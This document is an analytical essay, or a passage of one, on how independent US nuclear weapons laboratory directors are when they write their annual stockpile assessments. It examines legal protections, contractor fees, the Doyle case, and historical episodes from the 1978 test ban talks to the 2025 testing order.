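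Deciding whether a test is "necessary" involves both kinds of judgment. Suppose a director thinks there is a 5% chance that an aging problem has disabled every warhead of one type. Whether that makes a test necessary depends partly on how many other weapons the country has and how much it values the testing moratorium. A director should therefore state both the estimated chance of failure and the level of risk they consider acceptable. The President could then accept the estimate but choose a different level of acceptable risk.

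### Britain's return to state ownership

Britain had a similar arrangement for almost thirty years. Its Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Contractors began running it in 1993, while the Ministry of Defence kept ownership of the sites. A consortium held the contract from 2000, and by the end its members were Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs. The ministry ended the arrangement early and took full ownership of AWE's operating company on July 1, 2021.

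Much stayed the same for the people who vouch for the warheads. AWE remained a company with its own board and staff, and its scientists did not become ordinary civil servants. They used the same facilities and had much the same knowledge as before. But private shareholders no longer controlled AWE, and the ministry gained direct control over its leadership.

This removed one conflict of interest, since private shareholders could no longer profit from the contract. But it strengthened another, because the ministry now owns the company, pays for its work and relies on its technical advice. A government that wanted reassurance about its warheads might find it easier to pressure a company it owned. Britain also appears to have no public law like section 6117, which guarantees that a technical assessment reaches the head of government and the legislature unaltered.

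State ownership also did not enable British ministers to repeat AWE's calculations. Britain has only one warhead design laboratory, so it is less able than the United States to have one group of designers check another's work. Cooperation with American laboratories provides some outside review, but those laboratories work for another government.

If the United States made the same change, section 6117 would probably not need new wording, because it assigns the assessment to the head of each laboratory without specifying an employer. But the constitutional position would change, because a company created by Congress, with a government-appointed board, would look much more like Amtrak. The directors could no longer rely on being outside the government, and the lawfulness of their appointments would depend much more on whether their letters were only advice.

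## Keeping the director independent of government and company

A director who writes an unwelcome letter could anger both the company that runs the laboratory, which employs the director, and NNSA, which pays the company. Federal law forbids anyone to punish a director for presenting professional views. But NNSA also grades the company's work, sets its fee and decides whether to extend its contract, and the law might not cover an official who uses those powers to show displeasure.

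### The legal protection

Under section 6126 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability*, nobody may "take any action against, or otherwise constrain," a laboratory director from presenting professional views on the stockpile to the President, the National Security Council or Congress. The same rule protects the heads of the production plants and the members of the Nuclear Weapons Council. Congress also declared there that advice about the weapons should be "scientifically based, without regard for politics," but this is a nonbinding statement of opinion.

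Congress passed the first version in November 1997, five years before it wrote the annual assessment into law. An older edition of the U.S. Code contains that version under *The Public Health and Welfare*, and the amendment notes under *War and National Defense* show that Congress rewrote it in 2013.

| | 1997 wording | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who must not interfere | A representative of the President | Any individual, including a representative of the President |
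| Protected views | "Individual views" | "Professional views" |
| Subjects | Safety, security, effectiveness and reliability of the stockpile | Safety, security, reliability or credibility of the stockpile and nuclear forces, plus the facilities that support them |
| Audience | President, National Security Council, Congress | The same |

The most important change widened the group of people barred from interfering. In 1997, the rule covered only "representatives", who were Senate-confirmed officials of the Defense and Energy Departments, members of the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and officials of the White House budget office. A company's board member, a congressional aide or a less senior NNSA official could have punished a director without breaking the rule, but all of them are now barred from doing so. In 2019 Congress took the commander of Strategic Command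 off the list of protected people, probably because he was already protected as a member of the Nuclear Weapons Council.

The 2013 rewrite also introduced a small flaw. The old text barred action against a director "for presenting" views, which plainly covers punishment afterward. The new text bars action against a director "from presenting" them, so an official who had punished a director could argue that nobody had stopped the director from speaking. That argument should fail, because it would leave the ban on "any action against" a director with almost no effect, but Congress could rule it out by restoring the older phrase alongside the new one.

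The list of protected audiences leaves out the Secretary of Energy, the NNSA administrator and the press. A finished letter should be protected, since it is meant for the President and Congress. A director's blunt remark to an NNSA official about a draft is less clearly protected, and the ban on altering letters does not cover drafts.

Since 2013, the law has protected directors' views about facilities, but under the law this protection does not affect the government's internal budget process. A director may tell Congress that a laboratory needs a new reactor, and the White House may still leave the reactor out of its budget request.

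### What a punished director could do

Section 6126 sets no penalty for violations, names no office to investigate them, and gives the director no right to sue or to return to the job. Federal courts are reluctant to allow lawsuits under a statute that does not provide for them, so a director who lost the post would probably have to rely on an employment contract, whistleblower rules or Congress.

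The Energy Department's whistleblower program for contractor employees, known as Part 708, covers people who disclose unsafe, illegal, fraudulent or wasteful practices. A director who reports lower confidence in a warhead is giving a scientific opinion, which may not count as such a disclosure. The director could report the breach of section 6126 as a violation of law, but that would mainly protect against further retaliation. NNSA can also dismiss a complaint before anyone investigates it, which would be a conflict of interest if the complaint were about NNSA.

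Congress would probably be more useful. Its committees can call the director to testify and can question the Secretary of Energy in public. But they may not want to help a director whose warning has made a program they support look bad.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any director has invoked section 6126. The section has no complaint procedure that would leave a public record, and a dispute over a director's views would probably involve classified information. A director could also mention the section privately to an official who was pressing too hard, which may be its most practical use.

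### Choosing and removing a director

The company chooses the director, but the government has some control because the contract names the person who holds the post. NNSA's *Modification No. P00195* (2025) to Triad's contract lists Thomas Mason among the "key personnel" at Los Alamos. A Sandia contract document from the Department of Energy (2022) lists James Peery, Laura McGill's predecessor, in the same way. It also refers to a service requirement for key personnel and to the department's standard clause on replacing them, which generally requires a contractor to justify removing a listed person and get a federal contracting officer's written approval first.

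This approval could help a director whose company wanted a more agreeable replacement, but not if NNSA wanted one too. NNSA hardly needs formal power to dismiss a director, because a company that depends on it for money will usually notice when NNSA has lost confidence in a director and can replace that person itself. Neither section 6126 nor the annual assessment law gives a director a fixed term or requires anyone to explain a removal to Congress.

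The companies' boards also have interests of their own. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026) lists the company's governors in fiscal 2025. All six executive governors came from parent organizations: three from the University of California, two from Bechtel and one from Amentum. The board also had four independent governors, including Kevin Chilton and Richard Mies, both former commanders of Strategic Command. Chilton and Mies know what the assessments are for, and should find it easier than a Bechtel executive would to defend a director whose letter has cost the company money.

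An independent governor chaired the committee on ethics and audit, but one of the University of California's governors chaired the committee on nominations and compensation. It would be better for an independent governor to lead that committee too, since choosing and paying the director are the board's most direct ways of influencing the director's annual assessment letter.

### How NNSA sets the fee

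NNSA covers the cost of running a laboratory and also pays the operating company a fee, part of which depends on performance. Each year NNSA issues a plan with six goals, rates the company on each one, and decides what percentage of this award fee it has earned. Livermore's plan for fiscal 2026 calls this decision a "unilateral determination" by a single NNSA official. The company may ask to meet the official before the decision is made.

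Robbins (2024), a senior official at headquarters, gave the company 92% in the memo on Livermore's 2024 fee, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*. The following year McConnell (2025), another headquarters official, signed the decision for the Savannah River Site, a production plant, in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Award Fee Determination*. The present version of section 6126 applies to both officials, but the 1997 version probably would not have, because neither held a post that requires Senate confirmation.

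Unfortunately, NNSA settles the fee at about the time its leaders receive the directors' letters, which are due by December 1. Robbins signed on December 12, and NNSA's fiscal 2025 evaluations of Livermore and Los Alamos are from December 12 of the following year.

| Fiscal 2025 | Livermore | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Award fee at risk | $51.1 million | $28.5 million |
| Part tied to the nuclear weapons goal | $20.4 million | $10.0 million |
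| Share of total earned | 91% | 89% |
| Overall rating | Excellent | Very Good |

Livermore's company earned about $46.6 million of the $51.1 million, according to Tri-Valley CAREs' *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, an article by a local watchdog group. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory puts its total funds for that year at $3.706 billion, so the share at risk was:

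$51.1 million ÷ $3,706 million = about 1.4%

The $4.5 million that the company failed to earn was about 0.12% of the laboratory's funds. If NNSA had awarded 80% of the fee instead of 91%, the company would have lost another $5.6 million. Livermore's scientists would hardly have noticed, because their salaries and equipment come from the rest of the laboratory's funds, but the parent organizations would have, because the fee is their financial return for running the laboratory.

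NNSA has much more power over the laboratory through its budget than through the award fee. Livermore received $2.384 billion for weapons work in fiscal 2025. A 1% cut would have been about $24 million, roughly half of the award fee. A director who wanted to protect the laboratory rather than the company would worry more about programs than about the fee.

The award fee has changed little over time. Livermore's company could earn about $50.5 million in fiscal 2012, according to NNSA's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, so the 2025 amount was smaller after inflation. NNSA raised the available fee to about $59.8 million for fiscal 2026.

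### Whether NNSA grades the assessment

NNSA grades work on the annual assessment. Its *Triad National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) lists the assessment with surveillance, testing, modeling and other work on the existing stockpile, and says Triad exceeded expectations for most of that work. Livermore's 2026 plan also puts "assessment/surveillance" under a graded objective.

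The direct financial incentive is probably small. NNSA judges each goal as a whole and sets no separate fee for an assessment. If it had divided Livermore's 2025 weapons fee equally among the goal's six objectives, the one covering stockpile assessment would have been worth about $3.4 million. That objective also includes production and maintenance, so the letter would account for only a small part of that amount.

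NNSA has good reason to grade some of this work, since a laboratory that inspects too few weapons or delivers its technical reports late should earn less. The published part of the Los Alamos evaluation does not mention what Mason concluded about any weapon, and nothing in it suggests NNSA rewarded a favorable letter.

But officials can penalize caution without mentioning a letter. NNSA's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) said that the company's "conservative approach to testing" the W87-1, a warhead still in development, could raise costs and needed careful review. These tests involve no nuclear explosions and check whether the warhead can withstand the conditions it would meet between storage and its target. NNSA may well have been right, since unnecessary tests waste public money. Livermore still earned 93% of the fee for weapons work, but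 a company that reads such a comment learns that asking for more evidence can count against it.

The more subjective goals could be easier to misuse. In fiscal 2026, about $9 million of Livermore's fee depends on "mission leadership," which includes how responsive the company's leaders are and how well they work with the rest of the weapons complex. An official annoyed by a director's letter could lower that rating by a few points and give a routine reason for it. But the goal also rewards "critical self-assessment" and transparency, so a company could cite a frank letter in its favor.

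Section 6126 may not cover a lower rating, because it protects a director, and a lower rating cuts the company's fee. The director's lawyer could reply that cutting the fee would "otherwise constrain" the director. That seems the better reading if the official was responding to the letter, but the director would have to prove that the official was, which could be difficult. Livermore's score, for example, fell from 92% in 2024 to 91% in 2025, and an outsider could not tell from a change that small whether any particular document had influenced it.

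NNSA could solve much of this problem by adding a sentence to each grading plan. The sentence would let NNSA grade whether the assessment is complete and on time, but bar it from considering the director's conclusions or any request for more evidence when it sets the fee. The companies should apply the same rule to the director's own pay. If a director's bonus depended on the overall NNSA rating, a lower rating would reduce the director's pay as well as the company's fee. Triad's contract requires it to give the contracting officer details of its incentive pay plan, including how the plan puts pay at risk.

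### When the director also runs the company

The conflict between the director's two posts is clearest when the company has caused a problem that the letter should report. In fiscal 2025 Triad planned ten hydrodynamic experiments at a major Los Alamos facility and carried out five. In such experiments, researchers detonate explosives around mock weapon parts and use X-rays to see how the parts move. NNSA said that Triad had not put enough resources into the facilities that make the test articles, but NNSA also considered the postponed work less important than the five completed experiments.

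If the missing experiments had made a warhead harder to assess, Mason would have had to report that to the President and Congress as laboratory director. Because he was also president of Triad, he would have been giving them evidence of his own company's poor performance just before NNSA set its fee. Whether the delay affected any assessment is not public, but the law relies on the director to notice and admit such a problem even though he would bear some of the consequences.

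The company could give the two posts to different people. The president would then handle the fee and contract, while the director handled the weapons. But the director would probably report to the president, who would have an even clearer reason to care about money. Combining the posts at least gives the person who writes the letter the authority to move staff and equipment to fill a gap in the evidence.

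On balance, the posts should stay together, provided NNSA and the company ignore the letter's conclusions when they set pay. The letter should also say when the laboratory's management caused a shortage of data, because a reader could otherwise mistake the company's failure for a lack of government funding.

### Losing the contract

Losing a contract can hurt a company far more than a poor yearly rating. Los Alamos National Security, which ran Los Alamos before Triad, lost its contract about eight years before the contract might have ended. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds That Los Alamos Safety Culture ‘Needs Improvement,’ According To NNSA* attributes the loss to a series of serious safety lapses that shut down the laboratory's plutonium facility and an underground waste repository. It does not connect the decision to the annual assessments.

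NNSA had already used smaller penalties. Its *Los Alamos National Laboratory* page lists a notice that reduced the old company's fixed fee for fiscal 2014 and took back contract time the company had earned. So even a fixed fee and an earned extension may be less secure than they sound.

NNSA asked for bids in October 2017 and chose Triad from four acceptable offers. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 27* reported that NNSA had not published its reasons for preferring Triad. Some of the rival teams included partners in the old company, as did the winning team, which included the University of California.

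The parent organizations could therefore lose a contract together and compete for it again with new partners. The director could not do this as easily, because a new company normally brings in its own director. When Triad took over on November 1, 2018, Mason replaced Terry Wallace as director. A director may therefore have more to lose from a change of contractor than some of the company's owners.

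The change also came at an awkward point in the assessment cycle. Los Alamos directors usually sign their letters by the end of September. If Wallace did so, he signed at least a month before he left, and Mason would have had to answer the Secretary of Energy's questions about a letter he had not written. Mason took on the duty with the post, but the law does not require an outgoing director to explain any doubts to a successor.

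Long extensions make the threat less immediate. NNSA exercised five one-year options on Triad's contract at once, according to Defense Daily's *LANL Prime Is Latest To Have Entire Option Package Picked Up*, so Triad can stay until November 1, 2028. The company that runs Livermore recently received an extension without competition. NNSA said this would let it hold competitions for its sites every other year, which should encourage more companies to bid.

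According to the contract-tracking site HigherGov's *Definitive Contract DEAC5207NA27344*, the possible end date of Livermore's contract moved from 2027 to 2031, and its potential value rose from about $56.4 billion to $93.3 billion. Most of that is money to run the laboratory, not profit. But if award fees stayed at the 2026 level, the company could earn up to about $239 million over the four additional years, more than 50 times the fees it failed to earn in 2025.

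A contract extension of several years probably makes a director more independent at first, because no single letter can much affect the next decision, but the pressure returns as the extension nears its end. NNSA will have to decide who runs Los Alamos after November 2028 while Triad's director is still writing annual letters. It would help if NNSA published its reasons whenever it replaced a contractor, so that members of Congress could check whether a disagreement over a weapon had played any part.

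### Independence from whom?

Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, as it stood before the 2025 rewrite began, set the rules for federally funded research and development centers such as the three laboratories. It required each center to be objective and independent, and to disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency. In return, the center could see government and supplier data not available to ordinary contractors.

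These rules are mainly meant to protect the government from a contractor's private interests, for example by stopping a center from recommending a product because its parent company sells it. The rules do much less to protect the center from its sponsor, since a director who owes NNSA full disclosure can hardly withhold an unwelcome finding until the letter is ready.

NNSA bans arguing for particular projects in the technical reports. The ban is also meant to keep a laboratory's interests out of its findings, but an overly strict official could use it to remove a legitimate warning. For example, if a laboratory cannot assess an aging part because its only suitable reactor has broken down, the report is incomplete without that fact.

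The technical report should name the broken reactor and say which judgment has become less certain, but leave out the case for a replacement. A director can make that case to Congress separately, under the protection of section 6126.

None of these rules works well if the two sides distrust each other. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies led a panel that Congress created to study how the government runs the weapons complex. In 2014 the panel reported that trust between NNSA and the laboratories had badly eroded. The panel thought their partnership had become more like an ordinary customer's dealings with a contractor, with too much attention to detailed compliance. It recommended replacing award fees with fixed fees, which would also have removed one way to punish a director's company for an unwelcome letter.

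NNSA's recent complaints about Triad show why it might not want to rely on trust alone. In its 2025 evaluation, NNSA said that Triad had been slow to tell local federal staff about drone incursions and some unplanned environmental releases. NNSA also could not always rely on the system Triad uses to monitor its own performance. These problems justify close supervision of safety and security. They are a weaker reason to supervise a director's conclusions about a warhead, because the government needs to hear an opinion that its own officials might not share.

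### Staff below the director

Section 6126 does not protect the scientists who supply the director's evidence. The case of James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, shows how little protection a laboratory employee may have. It is only an indirect guide to what would happen to a weapon designer, because Doyle did not assess weapons and his dispute was about nuclear policy.

In February 2013 the journal *Survival* published Doyle's article calling for the elimination of nuclear weapons. He had written it on his own time, and the laboratory's classification office had cleared it. Within days, someone from the House Armed Services Committee asked about it. The laboratory's chief classification officer then decided that the article contained classified information, overruling three trained reviewers. The laboratory suspended Doyle's main security clearance for a month and dismissed him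 on July 8, 2014, after 17 years.

The two sides explain these events differently:

| | Doyle's account | The laboratory and its officials |
|---|---|---|
| The article | Managers disliked its message and used classification to punish him | Colleagues had raised a genuine concern about secrets |
| His clearances | Retaliation for the article and his complaints | A response to his refusal to hand over his home computer, and a routine review of who needed access |
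| His dismissal | Further retaliation | Part of a program of layoffs |

The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, reported several facts that support Doyle. The laboratory did not try to have the published article withdrawn, which is odd if officials thought it revealed important secrets. The laboratory dismissed Doyle the day after the Center asked NNSA about the dispute. Doyle also said that after an earlier article, a manager told him the laboratory would review future ones for political content.

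Other evidence supports the laboratory. Classification officials at the Energy and State Departments agreed that the article contained classified information. An internal review concluded that Doyle and the people who questioned his article had acted in good faith and found "no evidence of infringement of intellectual freedom," though it said the laboratory's rules on private writing were unclear. Doyle's former supervisor said the laboratory had struggled to find funding for his kind of expertise, which makes a layoff more plausible.

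Doyle's lawyer argued in *In the matter of James E. Doyle* (Mark S. Zaid, P.C., 2014) that Doyle was the only person in his group of 50 to lose his job, and that the odds of this were 2%. That figure would be right if the laboratory had picked one person at random, but employers do not choose layoffs that way. Someone whose work was hard to fund would have faced a higher risk. The timing of his layoff is more suspicious, though it does not prove a motive either.

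The whistleblower program never settled the question. Doyle complained in November 2013, before his dismissal, and NNSA rejected the complaint without a full investigation. He appealed to the Energy Department's Office of Hearings and Appeals, which upheld the rejection in June 2014, ruling that "a debatable assertion that an official misapplied classification guidance" did not reveal a substantial violation of the law. Doyle appealed to the Secretary of Energy that August and filed a separate complaint about his dismissal.

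That ruling matters for the annual assessments because most scientific disagreements are debatable. If a designer tells Congress that the director has overstated a warhead's margin, but cannot show a danger to safety or a serious violation of a rule, Part 708 may not protect the designer. The designer could speak to the red team without asking management, but would have no equivalent of section 6126 if a manager later retaliated.

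Even a director who is free to speak could receive only reassuring evidence if staff fear that reporting problems would hurt their careers. Congress should therefore extend section 6126 to anyone at a laboratory or plant who contributes to an assessment, reviews it or reports a weapon defect. The protection should cover technical views given to the director, the red team, NNSA or Congress. It need not cover every opinion about nuclear policy, and staff would still have to protect classified information.

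### A checklist for independence

Someone creating a similar post should check six parts of the arrangement:

| | What laboratory directors have | What would make them more independent |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The company chooses, and the contract names the director | Independent board members lead the selection |
| Pay | NNSA grades assessment work as part of the company's fee | The letter's conclusions have no effect on the fee or the director's bonus |
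| Removal | No fixed term under the assessment laws | The company and NNSA send written reasons to Congress before a removal takes effect |
| Access | Legal protection for views given to the President, the National Security Council and Congress | An outside office can investigate retaliation and restore the director's job |
| Data | A legal right to weapons data for peer review | Staff who supply unwelcome evidence have the same protection as the director |
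| Successor | The duty passes to the next director | The outgoing director leaves a signed statement of unresolved doubts, which also goes to Congress |

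## How the directors' judgments held up under political pressure

Since the 1970s, laboratory directors have repeatedly given advice in political fights over nuclear testing and weapons budgets. Their record is the best evidence of whether they stay independent in practice, but it is incomplete. The directors' annual assessment letters are secret, so outsiders rely on testimony, letters to members of Congress and other people's accounts of private advice. The first three episodes also came before Congress wrote the annual assessment into law in 2002.

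| Episode | Before the 2002 law? | Form of the advice | What the directors favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 test ban talks | Yes | Private, described later | Continued testing |
| 1995 zero-yield decision | Yes | Private, announced by Clinton | Accepting a ban, with funding |
| 1999 treaty hearings | Yes | Public testimony | They differed |
| Replacement warhead, 2005–2009 | No | Mostly public testimony | A new design |
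| Reply to JASON, January 2010 | No | Letters to a congressman, later public | Keeping the option of new designs |
| New START, December 2010 | No | Public letter to senators | A larger budget |
| Trump's order, 2025–26 | No | Secret letters, summarized by Wright | No test needed for reliability |

### 1978: two directors against a test ban

President Carter wanted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Harold Agnew, director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, director of Livermore, thought the United States could not keep its weapons reliable under one. They had already been drawn into the debate in Congress, and a 1977 U.S. Senate hearing record includes letters from both men to Representative Jack Kemp.

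By the spring of 1978, the Joint Chiefs were also citing the directors' opinion as one of their two reasons for opposing a test ban, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee Meeting*. The other was that the United States might be unable to detect cheating. General David Jones, who gave the Chiefs' reasons, then acknowledged that the directors had been thinking of a ban with no end date, so the Chiefs had used their opinion to answer a question they had not considered. The officials agreed to ask the directors about a ban of fixed length. The answer could easily be different, because a part that wears out after 15 years is no problem under a ban that lasts five.

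On May 20 Carter decided to seek a five-year ban. In June Agnew and Batzel met with Carter to argue against it, accompanied by Energy Secretary James Schlesinger, who also opposed it. Agnew later claimed that he and Batzel had changed Carter's mind.

Three people with comparable expertise wrote to Carter that August to disagree with the directors. Norris Bradbury had directed Los Alamos for 25 years, Carson Mark had led its theoretical division, and Richard Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. They argued that inspections and nonnuclear tests would reveal most faults, and that the plants could rebuild aging parts to the original specifications. The directors doubted that anyone could make exact copies decades later, when materials and suppliers had changed. They also expected to lose experienced designers if testing ended.

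The United States shortened its proposed treaty to three years that September, and the talks ended in 1980 without an agreement. The directors probably contributed to this, but so did disputes over verification and the collapse of relations with Moscow after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

In *Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder (1987) checked the directors' argument against a decade of test results. He worked at Livermore, so he had access to the classified data. He concluded that high confidence in the existing stockpile was justified. An appendix collected similar views from other weapons scientists, including Bradbury's group and Andrei Sakharov, who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb. But three of Kidder's Livermore colleagues told Congress the same year that continued testing was necessary. One of them was George Miller, who later became the laboratory's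 director.

The critics look right in hindsight, since the United States has gone more than 30 years without a nuclear test. But it relied on computers and experimental facilities that did not exist in 1978 and might not have been ready in time to help fix a weapon that developed a serious fault in the 1980s.

### 1995: a ban and a budget

By 1995 the United States had stopped nuclear testing and was deciding what a permanent treaty should allow. Some Defense Department officials wanted to keep the right to conduct explosions equivalent to up to about 500 tons of TNT, and the laboratories also saw value in small tests. A "zero-yield" treaty would forbid any test that produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

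That summer JASON, the independent group of scientists, studied the matter with several veteran weapon designers and engineers from the laboratories. It found that the United States could have high confidence in its existing weapons without tests. Test explosions of up to 500 tons could provide useful information about the first stage of a warhead, but mainly if they continued for many years, which would defeat the purpose of a permanent ban.

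Clinton chose zero yield in August. He said the Secretary of Energy and the laboratory directors had assured him that they could use the Stockpile Stewardship Program to maintain the weapons without testing. He added that the program would need support from the administration and Congress for at least a decade. He kept a way out of the treaty through Safeguard F.

The program initially received roughly $4 billion a year and paid for new computers and large facilities such as Livermore's National Ignition Facility. The directors' acceptance was therefore worth a great deal to their laboratories. Their condition was also reasonable, because a ban without the new tools would have left them with little basis for an opinion. JASON had no comparable interest in the program's budget, so its agreement is better evidence that the directors' technical judgment was sound.

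### 1999: the treaty in the Senate

The directors had to defend that judgment on October 7, 1999, when they testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee a few days before the vote on the treaty. John Browne of Los Alamos was confident in the program if it received full support. Bruce Tarter of Livermore thought it had a good chance of success but could not guarantee it. Paul Robinson of Sandia, the most skeptical, warned that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it kept to zero yield while other countries secretly conducted small tests.

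Robinson's testimony hurt a treaty that the president he worked for wanted badly. He also had less to gain from testing than the other two directors, because Sandia can test most of its components without a nuclear explosion. He had led US negotiations on test limits, so he knew the verification problem well. But he was giving advice about other countries' behavior, which an annual assessment doesn't cover.

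The three directors then issued a joint statement that both sides could quote. It said there could never be a guarantee, but that the directors were confident a fully supported program could maintain the weapons without testing. Garwin, who testified to another committee the same day, thought the treaty was in the country's interest and that the laboratories could maintain the weapons under it. Former defense secretaries, including Schlesinger, argued that confidence would decline without tests.

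The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. The directors were not the only cause, because many senators had already decided how to vote. The directors' differences show that they had not simply agreed on a position that suited all three laboratories. But within about a day they issued a joint statement that played down those differences, and a senator who read only that statement would not have known how much more worried Robinson was than Browne.

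### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The next dispute was over whether to keep repairing old warheads or design new ones. From about 2005 the directors supported the Reliable Replacement Warhead. They argued that each repair changes an old weapon slightly, and that after enough repairs it might be quite different from the design that was originally tested. A new warhead with larger margins would be less sensitive to such changes, and so less likely to need a nuclear test.

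Critics objected that nobody would have tested the new warhead. Sidney Drell, who had chaired the 1990 safety panel, and the former diplomat James Goodby doubted that an arsenal of untested designs could be more reliable than one that rested on more than 1,000 tests. They also saw a risk that a future president or military commander would insist on testing the new weapon before relying on it. In QMU terms, the critics expected more uncertainty from a design that the directors said would have a larger margin.

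NNSA selected Livermore's design in March 2007. JASON reviewed the plans that year and concluded that the laboratories needed more experiments and analysis before they could be sure of certifying the warhead. By then JASON had endorsed the finding that most plutonium pits would last much longer than people had feared, which made replacement less urgent. Congress withheld further money for the program, and the Obama administration ended it in 2009.

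This episode best supports the view that directors follow their laboratories' interests. The old weapons were in good condition, and the laboratories wanted design work. But the concern about accumulating changes was reasonable, and the directors could sincerely hold it while benefiting from it.

### 2010: a disagreement with JASON and a letter about money

In 2009 JASON examined that concern and found no evidence that aging and repairs had increased the risk to certification of the deployed warheads. It expected that similar repairs could extend the warheads' lives for decades with no loss of confidence in them.

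Representative Michael Turner, the senior Republican on the House subcommittee responsible for nuclear forces, asked the directors what they thought. Miller of Livermore, Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos and Thomas Hunter of Sandia replied in January 2010. Miller and Anastasio thought JASON's public summary had understated the difficulties. They did not expect the usual repairs to be enough for every weapon and wanted to keep the option of replacing nuclear components.

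The directors disagreed with JASON less than it seemed. JASON was describing what the evidence showed so far, while the directors were asking what they might need later. JASON also acknowledged that some proposed safety and security features would require more than ordinary repairs, and it shared the directors' worry that unstable funding was making it harder to keep skilled staff. In its nuclear policy review that April, the administration allowed the laboratories to study replacement but strongly preferred repair and the reuse of existing designs. The directors publicly endorsed the review.

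The administration then needed 67 Senate votes for New START, a treaty with Russia that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Republican senators, led by Jon Kyl, wanted more money for the weapons complex first. In November the administration raised its ten-year plan to about $85 billion. Senators John Kerry and Richard Lugar, who supported the treaty, asked the directors what they thought of the new plan. On December 1 Miller, Anastasio and Paul Hommert, who had succeeded Hunter, replied that they were very pleased with it and that it would let them maintain the weapons with adequate confidence and acceptable risk. The Senate approved the treaty three weeks later by 71 votes to 26.

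No group like JASON published a rival technical assessment of whether $85 billion was the right amount, so there was no good check on the directors' answer. Congress gave NNSA less than the plan called for as early as fiscal 2012. If the directors meant that $85 billion was the minimum for adequate confidence, they should have reported a problem in their later letters, but whether they did is secret.

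In 1977 and again in 2010, members of Congress asked for the directors' opinions when the answers were likely to be politically useful. The public episodes are therefore a biased sample of the directors' advice, with too many disputes over treaties and budgets and too few ordinary years.

### Trump's order on nuclear testing

On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War, his name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not explain what kind of tests. Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said they would be "system tests" and not nuclear explosions, as Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The United States already conducts such tests, for example by flying missiles with mock warheads. But Trump said on television that he did not want his country to be the only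 one that doesn't test, so it remained unclear whether he meant explosive tests.

An explosive test would have ended a moratorium in place since 1992. Former Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz warned that Russia, China and possibly others would almost certainly respond with their own tests.

The directors' response is hard to establish. CNN's *Department of Energy officials to meet with White House* (2025) cited two unnamed sources who said that Wright, NNSA administrator Brandon Williams and officials from the national laboratories planned to argue against explosive tests. One source estimated that obtaining useful scientific data would take at least 36 months. A test that would "just make the ground shake" could happen sooner, but would only be a political signal.

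The Energy Department called CNN's story "incorrect" and said no such meetings were scheduled in the near term, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE spokesperson* (2025). The denial may not have contradicted much of the story, because the department denied plans for a meeting with Trump himself, whereas CNN had described one with the White House and the National Security Council. Neither account names a laboratory director, so the episode is weak evidence that any of them resisted the President.

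Opponents of testing relied heavily on the annual assessments. Rosen and Heinrich (2025), two Democratic senators whose states contain the Nevada test site and two of the laboratories, wrote to Trump that the directors had again reported no need for explosive testing that year. They added that the Strategic Command commander and the two Secretaries agreed. Moniz said the officials had reached this conclusion every year since 1996.

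Williams, a political appointee, became more guarded. Before taking office, he had said that he "would not advise testing" (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*). In January 2026, he told the Exchange Monitor that it was "certainly not my job to agree" with Trump about testing. On May 13, Senator Rosen asked for his recommendation at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (*To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy and National Nuclear Security Administration*, 2026). The Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, told him to give his opinion but not his recommendation. Williams replied that testing had technical, geopolitical and political components, that he supported Wright on the technical one, and that the decision belonged to the President.

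Wright's testimony was clearer. He said that the laboratory leaders and the Strategic Command commander had "again certified our weapon stockpile as reliable." When Rosen pressed him, he agreed that assuring the weapons' reliability did not require explosive testing. But he said the President might have "other reasons" to order a test.

The dates make this a less impressive case of experts standing firm against a president than many have taken it to be. Los Alamos directors usually sign by the end of September, and in the 2005 cycle all the directors had finished by mid-October. If the directors kept to that schedule in 2025, they had signed before Trump announced his order. The Secretaries handled the package afterward, and Wright repeated its conclusion in public even though that conclusion offered no support for a test. Wright, rather than the directors, deserves some credit for that.

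### Reasons to test that the letters do not cover

Meanwhile, other officials were arguing for testing for reasons that had little to do with reliability. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators in March that Russia and China were secretly conducting underground nuclear explosions. He put the yield of the Chinese tests in the hundreds of tons. He said that refraining from similar tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage," the phrase Robinson had used in 1999. The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*, a Reuters report, notes that Moscow and Beijing deny the allegations and that some experts have challenged them.

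Better detection could help settle that dispute. A country can muffle a nuclear test by conducting it in a large underground cavity. In May, Williams described plans to surround a cavern in Nevada with sensors and set off many tons of chemical explosives inside it, to learn how to recognize such a test. NNSA (2026) announced on September 30 that it had carried out a subsurface chemical explosion there to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests.

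In November Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, gave another reason when he argued that the United States should test how modern electronics survive a nuclear explosion, because the existing models date from when transistors were thousands of times larger. Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again* (2026) quotes him as saying he is not confident that his own products would survive. Sandia exposes weapon parts to radiation in its research reactor, so Luckey was wrong to say the country does not test these effects "in any way," but he may be right that this leaves gaps for civilian equipment.

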